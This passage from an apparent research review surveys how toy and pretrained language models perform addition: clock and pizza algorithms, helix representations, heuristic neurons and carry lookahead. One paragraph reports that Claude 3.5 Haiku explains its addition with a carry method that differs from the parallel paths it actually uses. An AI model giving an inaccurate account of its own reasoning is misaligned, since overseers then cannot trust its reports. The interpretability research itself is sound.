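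When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They then varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. Above a certain level of attention, networks tended to learn the clock instead of the pizza, and the transition was sharp. It came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

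Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that passed the researchers' test for circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. However, the test requires each of the main directions in the embeddings to match a single wave, so a direction that mixes two frequencies fails even though it is periodic.

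### What counts as the same algorithm

Zhong and colleagues identify an algorithm by its intermediate steps. The clock multiplies the two inputs and the pizza averages them, so they count as different algorithms even though both give the right answers. The difference also shows in how the score responds to a small change in either number's embedding. The effects of changing one embedding and changing the other had a similarity of 99% in the fixed-attention network, compared with 33% in the standard network.

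McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole network. They compare it to a standard graph search method, which is the same algorithm whether the data is stored in a linked list or a queue. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise notes that many circuits can implement one algorithm.

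McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders on division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, each leaves several candidates, but only the number 10 fits both. A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, but the frequencies in a network have a similar effect. In the 70+50 example, frequency 14 leaves 7, 15 and 23 as candidates, and other frequencies count against 15 and 23.

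McCracken and colleagues tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, including the two kinds that Zhong and colleagues had compared. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the researchers had predicted. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, to which the original theorem applies.

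These results show that the networks have a lot in common, but the finding that they all use a single algorithm is weaker than it seems. Any neuron that responds as a sine wave meets the researchers' definition of an approximate remainder class, as they acknowledge in their proof. Finding sine waves in every network was therefore enough to conclude that every network used the abstract algorithm. The logarithmic rule also had an exception, because networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every possible frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

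Some of the same researchers later questioned whether the clock occurs at all. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons at one frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks the inputs filled a disc, as they would if the network had averaged the two numbers. If the network had already added the angles by this point, the inputs would lie around the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

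But networks whose MLPs receive similar inputs can still differ in their complete calculations. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (only on the difference) to 1 (not at all). Their pizza example scored 0.17 and their clock example 0.85. The two networks may start similarly and then differ in how well they remove the unwanted factor.

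More recent work also supports averaging as the first step. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "b=17, b+19". Attention finds the numbers and adds their vectors, and the MLP computes the answer from the sum. The MLP neurons again respond to a sum of two waves. This part of the network alone gave the right answer for 99.94% of number pairs, and it does the same job whether the question contains numbers or letters. The analysis covers a single trained network.

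A pretrained model with periodic number features could easily count as using the toy algorithm by McCracken and colleagues' standard, but Zhong and colleagues apply a stricter one, under which even two toy transformers trained on the same task may not count as using the same algorithm.

### Ordinary subtraction

Numbers wrap around in modular addition, so it's not surprising that networks represent them as points on circles. *2 digit subtraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies ordinary arithmetic, where numbers don't wrap around. It describes a one-layer transformer that subtracts one number below 100 from another, with a token for each number. The network outputs the sign of the result, then its size. It gets the size right 99.94% of the time.

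One attention head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller, so the network performs the same calculation whichever comes first. The input to each MLP neuron combines a part that changes linearly with the size of the numbers and a wave with a period of about 3.0, 2.6 or 2.1. Replacing all these inputs with a fitted line plus a wave reduced accuracy only to 99.92%.

The explanation of the next step is less certain. The author proposed that the neurons combine the waves into products, as in modular addition. But replacing the neurons' outputs with values computed from this description reduced accuracy to 20%, and accuracy recovered to 99% only after the author increased the size of the product terms. The author says they are about 85% confident in the overall account and didn't have time to test part of it.

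The subtraction network has features for size and for position on a circle. The periods of the circular features differ from the 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues found in pretrained models. This makes sense because each number is an arbitrary symbol and the training data contains no decimal digits, so the network could use any periods that separate the possible answers.

### Whether whole-number tokens lead to periodic features

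None of these networks learned from general text, so periodic features do not require pretraining. Whole-number tokens might produce them, but most of the networks also learned modular addition, and the task may matter more than the tokens. The subtraction model helps separate these explanations because it has whole-number tokens and periodic features, but its task does not wrap around. However, it is only one small network, and its author did not train a version with digit tokens for comparison.

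Whole-number tokens plausibly have this effect because they make addition harder to memorise. A network with digit tokens can add a column by memorising 100 pairs of digits. A network with a token for each number below 100 must handle 10,000 pairs and produce the whole answer at once. It can use a few waves to do this without memorising each pair.

Digit tokens don't prevent circular representations. The multiplication networks of Satariyan and colleagues use digit tokens, and some of their activations lie on a ring. Whole-number tokens may not guarantee periodic features either, since results have varied with the random seed in training experiments on ordinary single-token addition. The toy studies support whole-number tokens as one possible cause of periodic features, but they don't show that the choice of tokens matters more than pretraining.

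### Predictions for pretrained models

If pretrained models resemble these networks, their number tokens should have periodic features. This is the safest prediction, because such features appear in toy transformers with different architectures and on tasks with and without wrap-around. The subtraction model suggests that pretrained models should also represent each number's size, since ordinary sums do not wrap around. Researchers have described numbers in pretrained models as lying on a helix, which combines periodic features with a representation of size.

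The toy results suggest that a pretrained model should also add by rotation. If it does, its activations should contain cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for some frequency w after it has combined the two numbers a and b, and rotating this representation by a given angle should change the answer by the corresponding amount. Finding sine and cosine waves in the embeddings would not be enough, because the model might use them only to identify the numbers. The toy results don't predict whether attention or the MLP will do most of the computation.

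The periods should also depend on the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), for example, examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Its embeddings seem to contain waves of every frequency when the numbers are in their usual order, but they form a simple pattern when the numbers are ordered by discrete logarithm. A number's discrete logarithm is the exponent that produces it from a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding exponents, and its circles are ordered by exponent.

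This suggests that pretrained models use periods of 7 for weekdays, 12 for months and 24 for hours, a prediction that researchers have tested directly. It is less certain than the other predictions because each toy transformer learned only one task, whereas a pretrained model uses the same number tokens for dates, prices and sums, and might reuse one set of periods for all of them.

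## Circuit analysis of pretrained models on short sums

Researchers have mainly used sums whose answer is a single token, such as 36+59=95, to look for the mechanisms suggested by the toy networks. The model produces the whole answer in one forward pass, so it never has to write the highest digit before adding the units. Carries can still cascade, as in 55+48=103, but the model does not have to work column by column.

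Three research groups analysed sums of this kind and arrived at three descriptions. Two of the groups even examined some of the same models.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J 6B. Each prompt consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign, as in "226−68=", with no instructions or worked examples. They analysed only problems the models answered correctly.

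Researchers patched activations from unrelated problems into Llama 3 8B and found that only a few attention heads had much effect. Six heads are enough for addition. One of these copies the first number to the last position, one copies the second number, and one copies the operation sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then compute the answer. A probe could read the answer at the last position only from about layer 16 of 32. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced every other component's activations with their averages, the correct answer's score recovered 97% of what it loses when every component is ablated.

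Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the circuit working. For each one, the researchers recorded which problems activated it and which number tokens its output vector boosted. For many neurons, the boosted tokens matched the answers to those problems. One neuron in the last layer responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and the tokens it boosts most are 254, 255 and 253. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers being added, and their outputs seem to supply information to later neurons instead of boosting particular answers.

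Nikankin and colleagues call these heuristic neurons and sort them into five types:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result has a certain remainder | Results divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Results with 6 in the tens place |
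| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, raises the answer 0 |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated values | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Their main example is 226−68=158. One neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Those two conditions also fit 168 and 178, so other neurons have to separate the three. For instance, a neuron that fires for results from 130 to 160 would raise the score of only 158. A neuron in an earlier layer fires when the second number leaves a remainder from 5 to 25 on division by 50, as 68 does with a remainder of 18. The answer 158 ends up with the highest score because many neurons each raise its score slightly, and no single neuron determines the result.

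An automated test assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. The test included many heuristics, among them ranges of several lengths, remainders for 11 different divisors and a large set of digit patterns. Some neurons might therefore match one by chance, so the 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for neurons that have little effect on arithmetic.

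Ablation gives firmer evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one addition heuristic, the model correctly answered an average of 56% of the sums covered by that heuristic, compared with 86% of other sums. The remaining neurons could often still produce the right answer. In a second experiment, they ablated neurons whose heuristics applied to each particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. The descriptions therefore predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

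Heuristic neurons are less useful for predicting which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. By contrast, the mechanism proposed for Quirke and Barez's one-layer toy transformer predicts most of that model's errors.

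The researchers also tracked the neurons in saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that lasted until the end supplied on average 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Ablating 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. The grokking network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, memorised answers first. But the finished Pythia model answered only 30% of the additions in this range correctly, and the analysis starts after it had learned some arithmetic, so an earlier stage of memorisation remains possible.

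### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with instructions in the prompt. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. Most of the detailed analysis concerns GPT-J, whose neurons are easier to interpret.

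After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for numbers contain waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, which Zhou and colleagues (2024) had also found in a fine-tuned GPT-2. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation also increases roughly in a straight line with the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

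C is a matrix they fitted to the model's activations. With one circle and one line, increasing a moves the point around the circle and along the line, tracing a helix. The full version has four circles that share one line. For example, 47 is at 180 degrees on the circle of period 2, 144 on period 5, 252 on period 10 and about 169 on period 100. They included period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because they assumed the model would reflect the decimal system.

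To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they patched it into the model. Suppose the prompt is 12+30. The researchers would replace the activation at 12 with the helix formula's value for 47 and measure how much the score of 77 rises. At the best layer for each method, the average increases were:

| What the researchers inserted | Increase in the right answer's score | Share of the full effect |
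|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 100% |
| The helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| A polynomial with as many terms as the helix | 3.09 | 37% |

Most of the information GPT-J uses to add a number is therefore on the circles. Removing the helix from the activation impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

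The helix accounts for less of GPT-J's performance on some other tasks. It did well on subtracting 23, but the nine main directions of variation did better on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving equations such as x−a=0. GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain information that these three tasks use and the helix lacks.

At the equals sign, the activations also fit a helix for the sum, a+b. At some layers, this nine-term formula restored the right answer better than the 27 main directions of variation did. From these results and further patching, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in the following steps:

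- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
- MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a+b, with help from a few heads.
- MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The match is looser for individual neurons. With only 4,587 neurons left (1% of the total), GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept about three quarters of that performance. A similar replacement barely affected the toy transformer that subtracts two-digit numbers. GPT-J's neurons appear to respond to much that the formula doesn't capture.

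Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a+b. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the toy clock. However, the pizza algorithm also ends with periodic functions of a+b, so a helix for the sum is consistent with either algorithm.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a+b affects its answers less, and the researchers suggest this may be because it uses a different type of MLP. They acknowledge that the clock could be one of several methods a model uses together, and that models with digit tokens must need an additional mechanism to combine the digits.

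### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximated its MLPs with a more interpretable substitute containing 30 million features and traced which features contributed to an answer.

For 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned this explanation from its training text, separately from learning to add.

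The feature for 6+9 is also active in other contexts, such as a citation where the model seems to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which confirms that the feature affects the last digit in the real model. The wider account is less certain, because the researchers traced it in the substitute model and found their method informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

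A model that works this way does not need a separate carry. Once it has the last digit, it can find the answer with any estimate that is off by less than 5. If the last digit is 5, for example, an estimate of 92 gives 95, because 85 and 105 are further away. Cascades would not make this harder, since an estimate of 101 is good enough for both 55+44=99 and 55+48=103. When the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10. The toy transformers that work column by column should instead make errors concentrated in sums with long cascades.

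### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they learn complex mathematical algorithms. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, so their choice of models cannot fully explain the difference.

The heuristic and helix accounts conflict much less than they appear to, because a neuron with periodic input can respond as if it followed a simple rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons vary periodically with a, b and a+b, usually with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. Neurons ignore or dampen weak inputs, so they may respond only near the peaks. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a+b with period 100 and a peak at 165. If the neuron fires only when the wave exceeds about 0.59, it fires for sums from 150 to 180. It also fires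 for sums from 50 to 80, unless another part of its input, such as the size of the result, prevents this. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a range heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a larger mechanism that includes heuristics based on them.

McCracken and colleagues count the toy network for addition modulo 113 as implementing a single algorithm, though it could also be called a bag of heuristics, because only the combination of its waves singles out an answer. Range and modulo neurons that together single out 158 nearly meet their definition too. Under the stricter standard of Zhong and colleagues, which depends on the intermediate steps, neither study of pretrained models has identified an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the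 two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues show that some neurons respond when a result ends in 8, but they don't explain how the model computes that ending.

The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons read one shared representation of the result or each apply a rule to the original numbers, a and b. An experiment could test this by replacing the helix for a+b at the last position with the one for a+b+3, while leaving the helices for a and b unchanged. If the neurons read a shared representation, those for the old result should switch off, those for the new result should switch on, and the answer should increase by 3 on nearly every sum. If each neuron applies a rule to a and b, many should still support the old answer.

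The evidence so far favours a shared representation in GPT-J. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend mainly on a and b separately, while those from layer 19 onward depend mainly on a+b. Patching in the helix for a+b also raises the right answer's score, although this does not show whether individual heuristic neurons respond to the change. The question is more open for Llama, where the helix explains less.

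*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that because the carry is essential to the algorithm for addition, the circuits found so far may not be unique or faithful to what the model is doing. The objection applies most clearly to models that write one digit at a time. A model that produces the whole number at once might not need an explicit carry, as the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, so failing to find one does not show that the circuit is incomplete. But Nikankin and colleagues did not report separate results for sums with cascades, which would have shown whether the heuristics handle them as well as other sums.

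### When the model does the addition

Both the toy transformers and the pretrained models add at or after the equals sign. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how late a pretrained model can start adding. They used sums of two or three numbers from 0 to 100 and restricted the information each token position could receive from the others.

In the early layers, they replaced the activation at each position with its average over many prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The position for 20 in 42+20+15 could therefore represent 20 and that it was part of a sum, but had no information about 42. After that, only the last position could receive information from the others, and only for a limited number of layers.

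Llama 3 8B did not need to move any information about the specific numbers between positions for about the first 15 of its 32 layers. The last position could then collect that information in just two layers, 15 and 16. Under these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums it had got right before. It therefore does not need to add the first two numbers at the second number's position before adding the third, though the experiment doesn't rule out that it sometimes does so without the restrictions.

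The two layers match the earlier circuit analysis, in which Nikankin and colleagues found that the head copying the second number in Llama 3 8B is in layer 15 and the one copying the first is in layer 16. The same restrictions work less well for two-number sums, where Llama 3 8B retained 85.4% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B only 77.1%. The restrictions were developed on three-number sums, whose prompts have a different format, so the models may also use other routes for the shorter prompts. The six-head circuit for addition also includes heads in layers 2, 5 and 14, and these restrictions would block those heads' information about the particular numbers.

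The timing of addition depends mainly on token format, and models that were not pretrained can also add late. A toy transformer with digit tokens can spread the work over several forward passes, as the models of Quirke and colleagues do when they resolve carries after the equals sign. A model that writes the answer as one token has a single pass, whether or not it learned from general text.

The long wait is more likely to come from size or pretraining. A two-layer transformer needs both layers to carry out a two-step procedure, so it cannot leave one without information about the other numbers. A pretrained model also has to recognise that the prompt is a sum. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the long wait worked only when the averages preserved this general context. Performance collapsed when each position could attend only to itself from the start. Most toy transformers handle only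 one task, or only addition and subtraction, so they have much less to recognise.

### How much of the messiness comes from the method

Even the basic question of how well a model adds depends on the prompts. The same models have very different accuracies on addition in the three studies that tested open models:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mamidanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
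| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 0 to 100 |
| Instructions in the prompt | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-J | 23% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | 98.0% | 95.3% |

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that adding instructions improved accuracy significantly. All three groups mainly analysed sums that the model got right, so for GPT-J they examined quite different sets of sums. The circuit behind its correct answers in a range where it gets 23% right may differ from the circuit in a range where it gets 80% right. The problem is much smaller for Llama, which answers nearly all the sums correctly in every study.

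Circuit searches can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but a circuit extracted for one frequency group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to reproduce at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

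Repeating the search on tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, since the search discards one of two connections when either is enough, and small differences in the sample can determine which. Their tests could detect real differences, because the tests correctly distinguished two rules that small transformers had learned to apply in different contexts.

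This study's results suggest caution about counting components, although it did not test arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The operations could use different mechanisms, or the search could have selected different neurons from a redundant set. Testing whether the neurons selected for subtraction can also support addition would help distinguish these explanations. Redundancy also affects toy transformers, where it caused Quirke and colleagues' search to miss important heads.

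A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues ablated whole components and neurons, leaving all connections between the remaining ones in place. Quirke and colleagues did the same in their toy transformer. The high scores of both circuits show that the selected parts are enough for the task, but not that the proposed connections between them are right.

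Automated analysis may help find redundant components. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose and test explanations for ten components of the three-number addition circuit from *All for One*. The best agent explained eight correctly, including some that were causally redundant. The circuit was already public, so the agents might have recalled parts of the explanation from their training data.

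Sharing components with language could also make a pretrained model's arithmetic look untidy. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for such sharing in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. They extracted circuits for short calculations such as 2×1+3 and for language tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", then tested whether each circuit could perform the other tasks.

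The circuits for arithmetic and language were largely separate. Calculations written in numerals and in words had similar circuits, while calculating an expression and merely spelling it out had different ones, so the required operation mattered more than the symbols in the prompt. This makes interference from language a less likely explanation for the many partial mechanisms in arithmetic. However, the researchers compared connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, so arithmetic and language could still use the same neurons within an MLP.

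Kisako and colleagues' results also depended partly on circuit size. When they kept a fixed 2.5% of connections, a circuit for spelling out an expression could also do some of the calculation. This ability weakened when they kept only as many connections as spelling required. They also warn that a small overlap in connections does not prove that two mechanisms are independent, since a few shared connections can have a large effect.

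Some of the activity in GPT-J that the helix and the fitted formula miss probably helps it add. Replacing a number's activation with the helix loses 14% of the activation's effect on the right answer, and replacing the neurons' inputs with the fitted formula loses more. In the toy network for addition modulo 113, by contrast, everything in the answer scores outside the five main frequencies was noise. The two models were tested differently and on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

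Researchers could compare the two kinds of model more fairly by training a toy transformer on ordinary sums, with one token per number, and classifying its neurons with the procedure Nikankin and colleagues used on pretrained models. If most of the toy model's neurons were also classified as range, modulo and pattern heuristics, researchers could not use the classification to show that pretrained models add in a fundamentally different way.

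## Probes and error patterns that show how pretrained models carry

Digit tokens and longer answers bring back the lookahead problem, which single-token answers avoid. Researchers have mostly studied how pretrained models handle it by training probes and checking which sums the models get wrong. Only a few have changed a carry inside a model.

### Separate codes for separate digits

Like the multi-digit toy transformers, pretrained models seem to represent each digit of a number separately, even when the whole number is one token. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B, which has whole-number tokens, and on Mistral 7B, which has digit tokens. Each probe maps the activation for a number to a point on a circle with ten positions, one for each value of a particular digit. On new numbers below about 2,000,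 the probes together got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was 67% and 72% with base 5 digits, and at most 16% with any other base. A single probe for the whole number almost always failed.

These circles fit the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. The units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100, and the helix has circles with both periods.

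To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from replacing the number at random, and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably represents numbers in other ways too, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

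Llama's errors also tend to occur in individual digits. When it added seven numbers with a total below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Levy and Geva say that a model adding 132+238+324+139, which equals 833, is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834, as if it had processed one digit incorrectly.

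But a model would also write 823 if it carried 1 instead of 2 from the units, which add up to 23. A model with two paths like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku would write it too if it got the last digit right and estimated the total too low. Errors in single digits are evidence that the model handles digits separately, but they don't show how it carries.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that handle a single column. They measured how well each neuron's activation distinguishes the digit pairs in that column, such as 7+1 in the units. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer they searched belonged to a units, tens or hundreds group, and the groups overlapped little. Some of these neurons look like the heuristic neurons of Nikankin and colleagues. One in the units group responds to even results, and one in the hundreds group responds to results from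 900 to 999.

The researchers then copied one group's activations from one sum into another. If the units group from 261+512=773 is copied into 347+231, the model should answer 573 instead of 578. With the best selection threshold for each group, the answer changed as intended in 51% of sums for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, it did so in only 15 to 33.5% of sums.

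None of those sums involved a carry. In another test on the 8B model, the researchers copied the units group from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12, into 347+231. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more. The same happened between the tens and the hundreds, so the neurons that produce a column's digit mostly do not deliver its carry. Toy transformers also compute a column's digit and its carry separately. Researchers have found the components for both in toy models, but the Llama test doesn't show where the carry is.

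### One column of lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that pretrained models estimate a carry from the next column alone. Let t be the sum of the digits in that column, and let c be the largest carry that could reach it from further right. The rule picks at random between two values:

⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With two numbers, c is 1, so the two values differ only when t is 9. In 147+293, the tens add up to 13 and both values are 1, which gives the correct first digit, 4. In 147+255, the tens add up to 9, so the rule gives a carry of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the first digit is 3 or 4.

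This rule fails on a cascade because the digits that determine the carry lie outside its window. The one-layer toy transformer failed for the same reason, but its window was one column longer, so it could handle a carry that passed through a single column summing to 9.

The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3 8B. They first trained linear probes on the activations from which each model produces the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, the probes identified the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They identified the units digit correctly less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The researchers conclude that these models ignore the units when producing the hundreds digit. However, carrying only needs information about whether the units produce a carry, not the units digit itself, so a probe for that yes-or-no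 value would have been a more direct test.

Their accuracy test is more informative. They wrote 100 sums for each way a carry can affect the hundreds digit, and measured how often the models got that digit right:

| | Example | Lookahead rule | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
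| Carry from the tens | 252+163 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246+155 | 50% | 77% | 94% | 68% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 50% | 71% | 80% | 75% | 100% |

The models with digit tokens have trouble exactly where the rule predicts, but they do better than chance. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B scores 94% on cascades because it tends to carry when the carry is uncertain. But if a model had no information about the units, this tendency would lower its score in the last row as much as it raised its score in the row above, and the two scores would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 174% for Gemma 2 9B and 143% for Gemma 2 2B, so all three models must get some information from the units, though not reliably.

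The overall results agree with the rule, except for Gemma 2 9B. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, one in ten pairs sums to 9, so the figure is 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral scored 94% and Gemma 2 2B scored 92.2%. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, which is higher than the rule would achieve.

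With more numbers to add, carries can be larger and the next column determines the carry less often. The researchers predict 88% accuracy on the first digit for four numbers and 66% for eight. The accuracies of Mistral and the Gemma models roughly follow the predicted curve but drop below it for the longest sums.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predictions assume that the model guesses at random in every doubtful case. When four random units digits are added, the carry is usually 1 or 2. A model that used only one column but always guessed the more likely carry would be correct about 95% of the time. The decline in accuracy may therefore have causes besides a short window, such as difficulty adding many digits in the same column.

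Llama 3 8B made no errors in the two difficult rows because it writes a three-digit answer as one token. To make it carry between tokens, the researchers used six-digit numbers, which the model splits into two three-digit tokens. In 111382+111634=223016, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands, so the first token of the answer depends on it. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such sums. Llama 3 70B got that digit right in 48% of them, compared with 67% when the hundreds digits alone produced the carry and 79% when nothing carried. Carrying was not the model's only difficulty, since it often got the digit wrong even when nothing carried.

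Carry cascades are hard for Llama when they cross from one token to another and easy when they stay within one. This difference comes from the token format, because model size and pretraining are the same in both cases. The failures in Llama 3 70B also show that a larger model doesn't necessarily have a longer lookahead.

Researchers tested the rule by intervening in Gemma 2 9B. They copied the activations of the tens-column neurons from 347+482, where 4+8 produces a carry, into 347+231=578. The probability that the model would start its answer with 5 fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 49. The tens neurons therefore deliver the carry in this model.

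*Modular Arithmetic* reports the opposite for Llama 3 8B. With the same pair of sums, the hundreds digit mostly stayed the same. Token format may explain this difference too. Gemma writes the hundreds digit first, and at that step it needs the tens only for their carry. Llama has to produce the tens digit in the same forward pass, so its tens neurons are also used for that digit. But the two models differ in many other ways, and neither experiment changed a carry that had to pass through a column summing to 9.

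### A carry with decimal places

Instead of a yes-or-no carry, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate a decimal number, the carry potential. If r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right and so on, the carry potential is:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

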